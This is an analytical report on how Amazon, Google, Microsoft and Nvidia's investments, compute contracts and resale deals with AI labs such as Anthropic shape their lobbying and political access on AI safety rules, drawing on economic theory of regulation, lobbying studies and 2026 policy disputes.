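# How big technology companies' business ties to AI labs affect their political access and lobbying on AI safety

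## The companies, their ties to AI labs and their routes to government

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own parts of the companies that build the most capable AI models, and all four lobby governments on how to regulate those models. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior US officials that his researchers had got around the safeguards on a new model from Anthropic, an AI lab in which Amazon is one of the largest investors. A day later, the Commerce Department restricted the model and Anthropic took it offline (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

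The episode is hard to reconcile with the simplest view of such investments, which is that a company becomes the political ally of a lab it invests in. The wider question is whether business ties move a large technology company closer to its lab's policy positions, move it further away, or make little difference.

### The companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A partner company is a large technology company with a business tie to a frontier lab that it does not control. Some companies are both, because they train their own frontier models and also invest in another lab.

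- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq exchange since November 2026, after a record public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic is its closest competitor, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.
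- Amazon invests in Anthropic, sells it computing power and chips, and resells Claude to business customers through its cloud, as Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, sets out. It also trains models of its own.
- Google owns a stake in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and offers Claude on its cloud, while its Gemini models compete with Claude for the same customers.
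- Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power and also one of its shareholders, as Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, points out. In late 2025 it agreed to invest in Anthropic too.
- Nvidia designs the chips on which most labs train and run their models, and has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models and competes with both labs. Nolan does not list it among Anthropic's main backers, which makes it a useful comparison: a company of similar size and with similar interests in regulation, but without the same investment.

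### Kinds of business tie

A business tie can be a shareholding, a loan, a computing contract, a chip supply deal or a resale agreement. The larger partner companies have several of these with the same lab.

The partner companies' shares in Anthropic mostly carry no votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a Class N stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Class N carries the same claim on the company's value as ordinary Class A stock but generally no vote, and it becomes voting stock only when the holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board, and a company belonging to the seven founders holds just over half of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google therefore gain or lose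 with Anthropic's value but do not have the votes to decide how it deals with the federal government.

At the end of September 2026, convertible notes made up more than half the value of Amazon's holdings in Anthropic, according to figures that Cape Fear Advisors (2026) took from company filings in *Adding it Up*. These notes are loans that can turn into shares.

In a computing contract, the lab pays the technology company, often through a compute commitment, which is a promise to spend a stated sum on a supplier's computing power over a stated period. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon runs until April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). A chip supply deal similarly commits the lab to buying hardware. An investor that is also a supplier can therefore get back some of the cash it puts into a lab as payment for services.

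Under resale agreements, the partner company sells the lab's models to its own customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer both Claude and GPT models on their clouds, and sales through such marketplaces brought in close to half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reported. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, told investors that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its largest sources of revenue, so a weaker relationship with either company would hurt both its funding and its revenue.

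These ties can give companies different interests in the same policy. If a government forces a lab to withdraw a model, the lab's shareholders lose, and so does a cloud company that was selling the model, though some of its customers will switch to another model it sells. A supplier with a long contract may be barely affected unless the lab's ability to pay comes into doubt, while a competitor gains. Google owns shares in Anthropic, sells its models, supplies it and competes with it, so its interest cannot be inferred from the size of its shareholding alone.

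Outsiders also have an incomplete list of ties. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and landlords filed with the US securities regulator in 2026, and found eighteen relationships. Only four appeared by name in both sets of documents. Alphabet, Google's parent company, refers to the other party as "a private company".

### Routes to government

Companies reach officials in many ways, and the law requires disclosure of only some of them.

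| Route | What happens | Public record in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Registered lobbying | Employees or outside firms press officials on bills and rules | Quarterly lobbying reports |
| Trade associations | A shared body lobbies for its members | The association's own reports, which do not give each member's view |
| Election spending | Money goes to candidates, parties or independent groups | Donor and spending filings, with gaps where nonprofit groups are the donors |
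| Hiring former officials | A company gains contacts and knowledge of procedure | Registered lobbyists list past government posts; other hires file nothing |
| Technical advice | Staff test systems, brief agencies or comment on draft rules | Written comments are usually public, briefings usually not |
| Private calls | An executive speaks to an official directly | None as a rule, apart from press reports and later records requests |
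| Dinners | Executives and officials meet socially | Guest lists, if the host or reporters publish them |
| Staged public appearances | Executives join summits, signings and announcements | Video, photographs and transcripts |

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company that employs lobbyists must report each quarter how much it spent on lobbying, which issues it worked on, and which agencies and chambers of Congress it contacted. It does not have to report which side it took or which officials it met. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A company therefore need not list a chief executive who occasionally phones a cabinet secretary. The Act also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information.

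That exemption matters because partner companies are technical advisers as well as petitioners. In its only public account of its June contacts, a statement printed in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon said that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that it keeps such discussions private. A business tie can strengthen a company's position as an adviser. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, to 12 launch partners so that they could repair their own software, and Herrera and Nolan name Amazon and Microsoft among them. Such early access gives partners first-hand knowledge of a lab's newest model, which officials want and few others can supply.

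Election spending is easier to trace. Bond and McDaniel (2026) reported in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that supporters and opponents of AI put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 midterm campaigns. Much of this kind of spending in US elections goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must name their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. However, a donor may be a company, an investor or an executive acting alone, and a personal gift is weak evidence of an employer's policy.

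Public appearances are the easiest contacts to observe but perhaps the hardest to interpret. Herrera and Nolan describe a G7 roundtable in France in June 2026, held while Anthropic's models were still offline. Sam Altman of OpenAI sat beside President Trump, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sat across the room beside President Macron. The seating may reflect each man's standing with the two governments, but it doesn't show what either man asked for.

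Members of the European Commission and its senior officials must publish their meetings with lobbyists, including the subject, a record the United States lacks. Researchers can use it to see who met whom and how often, without relying on leaks.

### What "AI safety" means in these disputes

The phrase covers several separate policy questions, and a company can favour strict rules on one and fight them on another.

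The best-known proposals would require developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. Limits on release go further by letting a government delay or block a model. Liability rules determine who pays when a model contributes to harm. A court might hold a cloud company responsible either as the developer of its own models or as the seller of a lab's models.

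A federal law preempts state laws when it overrides them or forbids states to legislate on the same subject. Several states have passed AI laws, and companies complain of a "patchwork". Preemption can come with a demanding federal standard, a weak one or none, so a company's call for "one national rule" reveals little unless the company says what the rule would contain. Congress had not settled the matter by late 2026. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal regulation that year was almost unimaginable. After the November elections, Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that a federal standard was possible, but did not expect the patchwork to end.

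Export controls are government limits on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. For years, the debate over AI export controls was about chips, especially Nvidia's sales to China, on which Nvidia and Anthropic disagree. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same kind of control to models. Under the US "deemed export" standard, giving a technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. Herrera and Nolan explain that the control worked as a ban on release because Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality and the restriction also covered its own foreign employees.

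The dispute over military use of AI is about contracts as much as laws. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In response, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work. Partner companies that resell Claude and also sell to the Pentagon had customers on both sides of the dispute.

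Accusations of regulatory capture, in which rules serve some or all of the regulated companies at the public's expense, recur across all of these subjects. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, called Anthropic's support for regulation a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Herrera and Nolan). He argues that costly rules keep smaller rivals out. Critics of the larger companies make the opposite charge, that lobbying blocks necessary rules. Proving either charge requires showing that the company's efforts shaped the rules and that the result harmed the public. A company's support for a rule that suits it is not enough to show either.

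### Access, lobbying and influence

Political access is the ability to reach officials directly. Lobbying is an attempt to change what they decide. Influence exists only if that attempt changes the decision. Much writing on technology companies confuses the three, and most of its errors come from this confusion.

Contact with officials doesn't prove that a company lobbied on AI safety, because executives also talk to them about data centers, tariffs, taxes and government contracts. Jassy's White House call, for example, had been scheduled to discuss an unrelated topic. Lobbying doesn't prove influence either, since companies often spend the most on issues where they expect to lose, and officials may already have made up their minds. In June Axios reported calls from at least five companies besides Amazon, so it is hard to say what any single call changed. Anthropic talked with the administration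 for hours but could not stop the order.

Companies can also influence policy without contacting officials. An official who expects a large employer to object may drop a proposal before the company says anything. No record captures this, so little recorded lobbying doesn't prove that a company has little influence.

The US government can also put pressure on these companies, because it regulates them, buys from them and can single one out. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its stance on safety might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. A partner company that stays silent while its lab is in trouble with the government may disagree with the lab or fear the same treatment.

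Access also depends on who holds office. In early October 2026, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) described industry leaders who were warmly received at the White House and were bracing for a Democratic Congress. A month later Democrats won both chambers, which gave them the power to open investigations and block the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). A company's friendship with the president is of limited use before a hostile committee and may count against it.

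Even solid proof that a company influenced officials would not show whether its business ties to a lab were the reason. Amazon might warn officials about a dangerous model because it owns part of the lab and wants the flaw fixed, because it sells a competing model, or because attacks using the model would harm its cloud customers. Isolating the effect of the tie would require knowing what the same company would have done without it. The nearest substitutes are to compare a company's behavior before and after it invests, or to compare a partner company with a non-partner such as Meta.

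No single kind of evidence covers all of this. Economic theory can be used to predict which way a shareholding should push a company, but the predictions depend on assumptions about control and competition that may not fit these contracts. Experiments can isolate the effect of money or status on access, though they mostly involve legislators' offices and ordinary donors rather than cabinet secretaries and billionaires. Contracts and securities filings show what a company stands to gain but don't explain its conduct. Lobbying reports quantify effort but don't separate AI from tax, privacy and antitrust. Guest lists and meeting records show who was present, but not what they asked for. Stated positions are public and comparable, but a company risks little by adopting one if a trade association is working for the opposite result. Close studies of particular disputes come nearest to showing cause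 and effect, but there are few of them, they cover cases dramatic enough to reach the press, and they rely heavily on unnamed sources who favor one side.

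## What economic theory predicts when a company owns part of a lab

Research on lobbying gives several reasons to doubt that a company that invests in an AI lab will become the lab's political ally. The economic argument for expecting an alliance is that a shareholder loses when the lab loses value, so it should oppose any rule that would lower that value. The classic papers on lobbying predate big technology companies' investments in AI, so applying them here takes some inference.

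### Why a company might want a rule

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out the regulation they get, and that it works mainly for their benefit. People now call this idea regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in the article (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*). He listed four things an industry may want from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, policies that affect substitutes and complements, and help in fixing prices. Cash has limited appeal because new firms enter the industry and take a share of it.

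Of the four, substitutes and complements matter most for partner companies. Stigler wrote that butter producers want to suppress margarine, a substitute, and encourage the production of bread, a complement. For a cloud company, a lab's model is both. It increases demand for the computing power the company sells, but it competes with the models the company trains itself. Stigler's theory predicts that the company will favor rules that increase demand for computing and oppose rules that help the lab's models at the expense of its own. The theory doesn't predict, in general, whether the company will support a rule that does both.

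Stigler's evidence also shows that one industry's interest rarely determines policy by itself. By the early 1930s, every American state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Stigler found higher limits in states where farms had more trucks, where rail journeys were longer and trucks therefore threatened railroads less, and where more roads had good surfaces. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He also noted that politics often favors small firms. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest 3.8%.

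A company may even want a rule that costs it money. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models an industry in which one dominant firm sets the price and many small firms follow. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of producing each extra unit, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm profits if the price it can charge at its old output rises by more than its own average cost. This works best when customers have few alternatives. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

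AI safety duties fit this model only partly. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional models deal with costs that vary with output, but an audit or a safety plan costs about the same however many customers a developer has. A fixed cost hurts small rivals by driving them out or discouraging them from starting, not by making it more expensive to serve each additional customer. As a hypothetical example, a duty costing $20 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer with $20 billion in sales, and 20% of the revenue of one with $100 million.

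Such a rule may still be a good one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example of American drug testing. Requiring proof that a drug is safe and effective may benefit the public on balance, even though large companies can afford the testing far more easily than small innovators can.

According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, large companies can benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals more. A partner company and its lab are both large, so they share a reason to support rules that apply to every developer. That reason disappears if the rules exempt small developers. If a rule applies only to the lab, the partner gains from the burden on a competitor but loses on its investment in the lab.

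### What a shareholding changes

*Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) distinguishes two things a company can gain by owning part of a competitor: financial interest, which is a claim on the competitor's profits, and corporate control, which is power over its decisions. A company with a claim on 15% of a competitor's profits loses less when a customer switches to that competitor, so it has less reason to compete for those customers or lobby against the competitor in Washington. The competitor's managers have no similar reason to hold back against the investor unless the investor can reward or remove them. Non-voting stock in an AI lab should therefore reduce a technology company's opposition to the lab more than the lab's opposition to the company.

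Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, O'Brien (2019) argued that knowledge of how ownership turns into control was "unsettled" and that the studies behind the debate were only loosely connected to theory. One difficulty is that investors who own parts of several competitors have no obvious way to coordinate. Forsbacka (2024), in *The proxy advice industry and common owners coordination*, examined one possible way, through a firm that advises 70% of institutional investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings. This depends on shareholders having votes, and partner companies' stock in Anthropic generally has none.

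The closest evidence on politics concerns asset managers. In *Investing in influence*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2025) studied donations by political action committees, through which American companies give money to candidates. After an investor bought more than 1% of a company, the company's committee became 31% more likely to give to a politician whom the investor's committee supported. The same pattern appeared when index funds bought shares only because a company had joined a stock index, so shared politics is unlikely to have prompted the purchase. The company's donations shifted more than the investor's around the time of the purchase, so the company was probably adapting to the investor.

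The effect grew when the investor gained a seat on the company's board, and when managers faced contentious shareholder votes and might need the investor's support. Partner companies with non-voting stock lack that influence, although a lab that relies on an investor for computing power has other reasons to please it. If the finding applies to AI labs, Anthropic would be expected to move towards Amazon's politics, rather than Amazon becoming Anthropic's ally.

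*The Role of Institutional Investors in Corporate Lobbying* (Jiao, 2019) found that companies lobby more when their institutional investors also lobby. The investors push for the same bills as the companies they invest in and share lobbyists with them. If a lab and its partner company did the same, their lobbying reports would list some of the same bills and lobbyists.

### Who lobbies, and what lobbying achieves

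A company that wants a rule may still leave the lobbying to others. *Collective action* (Olson, 2008) restates a problem that Olson first described in 1965. Everyone in a group benefits when the group gets what it wants, including members who did nothing. If ten identical companies want the same tax break, each gets only a tenth of the benefit of its own lobbying. When members' stakes differ, the one with the most to gain tends to do most of the lobbying.

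When a rule threatens an AI lab, the company with the most at stake is usually the lab itself. Suppose a rule would cut a lab's value by $20 billion and a partner owns 15% of it. The partner's $3 billion loss would justify a large lobbying budget. But the lab and its other shareholders stand to lose $17 billion and will lobby anyway, so the partner's own lobbying would often add little. A partner may therefore stay silent even if it cares a great deal about the rule. It has more reason to act when it can do something the lab cannot, such as reach an official who refuses to talk to the lab.

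Olson expected small groups to organize more easily than large ones. That favors the few partner companies over the millions of people AI rules are meant to protect.

*Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) models lobbying as an auction in which interest groups offer contributions in return for trade protection, and politicians weigh the money against voters' welfare. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in *Protection for Sale*, expressed the government's aim as βW + (1 − β)C, where W is public welfare, C is total contributions and β is the weight on welfare. Using data on American trade barriers in 1983, they estimated β at about 0.98. This means a dollar of public welfare counted about 49 times as much as a dollar of contributions, though they could rule out a government that cared only about welfare. AI policy is very different from trade barriers in 1983, but if the weights were similar,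 companies would win mainly where their gains did the public little harm.

In the model, the government chooses the policy that maximizes the total gain to itself and all the organized groups, however the groups divide the gain among themselves. When a partner buys part of a lab that already lobbies, some of the lab's gain passes to another organized group, but the total stays the same. So in this model, a business tie can change who lobbies without changing what the government decides. The decision changes only if the partner's money or contacts bring in an interest that nobody was representing before.

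Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists supply labor to legislators who already agree with them. They use this to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with such legislators, which makes little sense if the aim is to change minds or buy votes. A legislator cares about many subjects and has limited time and staff. A lobbyist specializes in one subject and can provide analysis, drafting and news of what other legislators intend. The legislator must add some effort to use this help, so it works like a matching grant. Progress on the lobbyist's subject then takes less of the legislator's effort relative to progress on other subjects, so the legislator works on it more.

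It follows that lobbyists will help their strongest allies most, especially powerful ones such as committee leaders. They will avoid opponents and seldom approach the undecided. Policymakers may also deliberately induce lobbyists to provide this help, as they do in *Strategic Legislative Subsidies* (2019), a later model of the same process.

A partner company learns about its lab's models early, so it can give officials this kind of help, but the information may well damage the lab. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist. If officials learned that a partner had hidden a dangerous flaw in a model it partly owned, they would trust the company less on every other subject too. A business tie can therefore give a company both the knowledge and the motive to report bad news about its lab.

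Informational theories also make lobbying budgets harder to interpret. Foster (2021) found that companies with interests in many issues spend less on lobbying than more specialized companies, so a modest budget at a company with broad interests is weak evidence that it cares little about policy.

### Adding up a partner company's interests

These ideas pull in different directions, but a simple sum can put them side by side. A partner company's gain or loss from a proposed rule is roughly

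**s·ΔV + m·ΔC + ΔR + ΔG**

- s is the share of the lab that the company owns, and ΔV is the change in the lab's value.
- m is the company's profit margin on sales to the lab, and ΔC is the change in those sales over the life of the rule.
- ΔR is the change in profit from the company's own models.
- ΔG is the change in the value of the company's standing with government, which may affect its contracts, merger approvals, tariffs and chances of being left alone.

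Suppose a rule lets the government delay a lab's new models. A company acting only for profit backs the rule if the company's resulting gains and losses add up to more than zero. All the figures below are invented.

| Part of the sum | Invented figures | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding, s·ΔV | 14.7% × −$20bn | −$2.94bn |
| Sales to the lab, m·ΔC | 30% × −$5bn | −$1.50bn |
| Own models, ΔR | | +$1.00bn |
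| **Total before goodwill** | | **−$3.44bn** |
| Total if ΔG is $5bn | | +$1.56bn |
| Total if ΔG is $2bn | | −$1.44bn |

The company backs the rule only if the resulting goodwill is worth more than $3.44 billion. It opposes the rule if the goodwill is worth $2 billion but supports it at $5 billion, even though the rule badly damages its own investment.

In this example, the shareholding changes the company's position only if goodwill is worth between $0.5 billion and $3.44 billion. Without shares in the lab, the company would still lose $0.5 billion before goodwill, because its lost sales outweigh the gain to its own models. It would therefore oppose the rule if goodwill were worth less than $0.5 billion, whether or not it owned shares. Above $3.44 billion, it would support the rule either way. In a study of many rules, a sizable stake might thus appear to have no effect most of the time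 but still decide the company's position in a few cases.

The sales figure, ΔC, depends on the contract. If the lab has made a long-term commitment to buy compute, ΔC may be close to zero for as long as the lab can pay. A cloud company also loses less if it can sell the unused capacity to someone else. Fees from reselling the lab's models would need a separate term.

Suppose a chip seller owns a small part of a lab and sells heavily abroad. The lab may favor strict export controls because they hold back its foreign competitors. The controls might raise the lab's value, but the chip seller would receive only a small share of that gain and would lose its foreign sales, which here take the place of ΔR. It would oppose the lab on export controls unless it expected a very large reward in goodwill. A rule that delayed one lab's models would concern the chip seller much less, because other labs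 would keep buying its chips.

A company that owns stakes in two rival labs gains or loses according to their combined value. If a rule moves customers from one lab to the other, the company's loss on one stake offsets some or all of its gain on the other. If it also sells computing power to both labs, it keeps much of that business. Theory therefore predicts that the company will stay out of disputes between the labs, unless it owns much more of one than the other. A rule that shrinks the whole market lowers the value of both stakes, so the company should be more active in lobbying on rules that affect both labs.

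### What the sum cannot explain

The greatest weakness of this account is that outsiders cannot observe ΔG, the value of goodwill, and the company itself may have only a rough idea of it. Anyone can explain a company's support for a costly rule by assuming that ΔG was large, or its opposition by assuming that ΔG was small, so the account does not explain why the company chose one over the other.

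Managers may also act on their convictions. An executive may report a dangerous model because it seems right, or oppose a rule out of a general dislike of government. Bertrand and colleagues offer some evidence that such motives matter. As institutional investors' stakes in companies grew, the companies' donations shifted away from the politicians who mattered most to their business and became more like the personal donations of the investors' employees. The effect was stronger for more partisan investors. This suggests that ownership spread the investors' political views more than it served the companies' profits.

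To limit the problem of ΔG, researchers can compare how one company responds to two rules under the same administration, when the value of goodwill should be similar. They can also use the comparison with Meta, which deals with the same officials. Neither comparison is perfect, since a president may favor one company over another or care more about one rule. Both work best when researchers write down the expected result before the companies take a position. The predictions below could all turn out to be wrong.

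| Possible cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholding | A company moves towards its lab's position after investing, and further as its stake grows | No change after investment, or the same change at Meta |
| Shared lobbying, as in Jiao's study | Partner and lab lobby on the same bills and use some of the same lobbyists | No more overlap than between the lab and a non-partner |
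| Free-riding | A partner leaves rules that affect only the lab to the lab | Heavy lobbying by the partner where the lab already lobbies hard |
| Raising rivals' costs | Large developers back fixed duties on everyone and resist exemptions for small firms | Large developers press for those exemptions |
| Lobbying as information | Partners deal mostly with officials who already share their aim, and provide technical detail | Most contacts are with opponents or undecided officials |
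| Sales outside the lab | A chip seller opposes export controls even when its lab supports them | Its opposition softens after it invests in the lab |
| Stakes in two rival labs | The owner stays neutral when the labs disagree | It repeatedly sides with the lab in which it owns less |

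## Experiments, market studies and interviews on what access buys

A company's standing with government, ΔG in the sum above, is hard to observe, but researchers have measured parts of it. They have studied who gets a meeting with a member of Congress, how share prices move after an executive visits the White House, and how much a lobbyist earns from knowing a senator. The strongest evidence predates the current AI industry. Newer studies cover AI directly, but they describe how companies try to influence policy without measuring how well it works.

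### Donors and meetings with Congress

Evidence that donors get more meetings than other people proves little by itself, because people tend to give money to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman (2016) avoided this problem with a field experiment, reported in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 congressional offices to meet about a dozen of its local members, who wanted their representative to cosponsor a bill banning a chemical. All the members had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices that they were donors.

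Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into 64 sets of three, matching representatives on ideology, environmental voting record, years in office and similar traits. In each set, the scheduler for one randomly chosen office received an email about a meeting with "local campaign donors", and the other two schedulers received one about "local constituents". One office in the constituent group dropped out after an employee sent it the wrong email.

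| Most senior person the group met | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% | 0.07 |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% | 0.006 |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% | 0.005 |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% | 0.26 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the label had no effect. The label made little difference to whether an office granted a meeting, but a large difference to who attended. A member or chief of staff met the group in 8 of the 64 "donor" offices and 3 of the 127 others. The experiment is good evidence that the label helped, but these counts are too small to estimate precisely how much.

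The experiment does not show why the label helped. The emails did not include the donors' names, the amounts they had given or any claim that they had supported that particular representative. Staff may have hoped for future donations, or assumed that donors knew more about the bill or cared more about it. The experiment also does not show whether better access changes policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

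In a second experiment, by contrast, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no evidence that donors had greater access. Their paper, *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how municipalities in five states complied with freedom-of-information requests. The two results may be compatible, because a city has a legal duty to answer a request for records, whereas a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. Money or status should matter more where officials have that choice, as they do with private calls and dinners.

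### White House meetings and share prices

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, studied a level of access closer to that of the partner companies. They searched White House visitor logs from 2009 to 2015 for top executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, and found 2,401 meetings with federal officials. In a given year, about 11% of the companies had an executive visit, but those companies made up about 40% of the total market value. Companies were more likely to have access if they were large, spent more on lobbying, held more government contracts or had given more to Barack Obama's presidential campaigns.

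Brown and Huang's main measure was the abnormal return, the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements do not explain. They found that abnormal returns added up to about 0.38% on average from one day before a meeting to ten days after it. The average was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent and 0.27% for the rest.

A price rise after a meeting does not prove that the meeting caused it. An executive might visit because a contract is nearly ready to sign, and the shares would have risen anyway. Brown and Huang partly address this problem by looking at what happened when the White House published the logs, some time after the visits. Shares rose again around the publication dates, especially when the press had not already reported the visit, so investors apparently treated the visit itself as good news.

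The 2016 election was another test, because Donald Trump's victory suddenly made access to the Obama administration worthless. In the three days after the result, companies with that access did about 0.70% worse than otherwise similar companies, after accounting for differences in campaign donations, lobbying and government contracts. Other explanations are still possible, since companies close to Obama may also have been the ones Trump's policies threatened most.

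To find the source of the gains, Brown and Huang then compared companies that had meetings against similar companies that did not, before and after the meeting dates. The companies with meetings later received more government contracts and more favorable regulatory news. The contracts are firmer evidence than the news, because the researchers judged regulatory relief by the tone of news reports rather than the regulators' decisions.

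One of their examples, from a 2015 *Wall Street Journal* article, concerns Google, a partner company. The article linked Google executives' frequent White House visits to the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop an antitrust investigation of the company. The article may be right, but a single case cannot show what the commission would have done without the visits.

Nobody could repeat the study for Trump's first term because his administration closed the visitor logs to the public in April 2017, citing national security and privacy (FA Magazine, *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price*).

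### What lobbyists lose when a senator leaves

Companies can also buy access by hiring people who already have it. Lobbyists often say that clients pay former officials for their knowledge of policy and procedure, while critics say that clients pay for the officials' connections. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these explanations by studying lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress. When the member leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact in power but knows as much about policy as before.

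Blanes i Vidal and colleagues used lobbying reports from 1998 to 2008. Their model, with the control variables grouped together, is

**log(revenue) = α + βP + controls**

α is a fixed level for each lobbyist, which accounts for lasting differences in ability, and P is the number of the lobbyist's former employers still in Congress. β measures how much each of those former employers is worth to the lobbyist. The controls include the lobbyist's experience and any change that affected all former staff of the same party and chamber, such as a party losing its majority.

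Lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when the senator left office. The median former staffer lost about $182,000 a year, counting the full value of every contract that listed the lobbyist. Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped in the first six months after the departure and was still about 20% lower three years later.

The loss also depended on the senator's power. Lobbyists lost 36% if their senator sat on the Finance Committee and 31% if the senator sat on the Appropriations Committee, but had no measurable loss if the senator sat on neither. House members' departures had no clear effect on average, but lobbyists tied to the House's tax-writing committee lost 35%.

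These results are evidence that clients pay for more than expertise. Expertise may still be valuable, since the average lobbyist kept about three-quarters of the revenue, but that remainder also includes the value of other contacts, which the study did not measure. The results are also compatible with the theory that lobbying works by giving officials information, because an official may listen more readily to technical advice from a trusted former colleague.

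The study covers only outside lobbying firms, not lobbyists whom companies employ directly, because the companies' reports do not show what each lobbyist earns. It also provides no direct evidence that clients got the policies they wanted, though their willingness to pay suggests that they expected to.

Both the departing senators and the 2016 election indicate how quickly access can lose its value when an office changes hands.

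### What AI policy experts said in 2024

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with specialists in January and February 2024 about how AI companies influence policy. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with experts from European Union and British policy organizations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose AI.

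| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | What interviewees meant |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Deciding which problems officials discuss, for example by warning that regulation would help China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, panels and trade associations |
| Academic influence | 10 | Funding research, or supplying computing power that universities lack |
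| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or publicizing only favorable examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials' deference to executives' technical or social standing |
| Media influence | 7 | Shaping how the press covers AI |

Only four interviews identified donations and gifts as an important channel at the time. This seems to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's result, but the status of chief executives of large AI companies may be enough to get them meetings without donating. One interviewee said elected officials wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", and another described company executives who dismissed outside experts as people who had never built anything. An official who accepts that argument will take advice on AI safety mainly from the companies that would have to follow the rules.

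A former congressional staffer said that technical arguments favor the companies because a company debated on its own statistics can always produce more numbers. The staffer compared this to debating the military about its strategy. Another interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had left to work on public policy at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The aide's move may have helped, but Microsoft's size and its partnership with OpenAI could also explain the invitations.

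The counts show how many people considered a channel relevant, not how much policy it changed. The interviewer also showed each person a list of possible channels before asking which mattered, and this probably made some answers more common.

Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024, although many worried about companies' influence. Most feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors. One of the three thought AI developers were not yet trying to use regulation to keep rivals out because they had not turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds for a lab such as Anthropic, whose revenue has reached billions of dollars a year.

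### Newer studies of AI lobbying

In *Generative Influence*, Public Citizen counted more than 3,500 people who lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The count shows how much companies and other groups care about AI policy, but with so many lobbyists, many may offset each other's influence.

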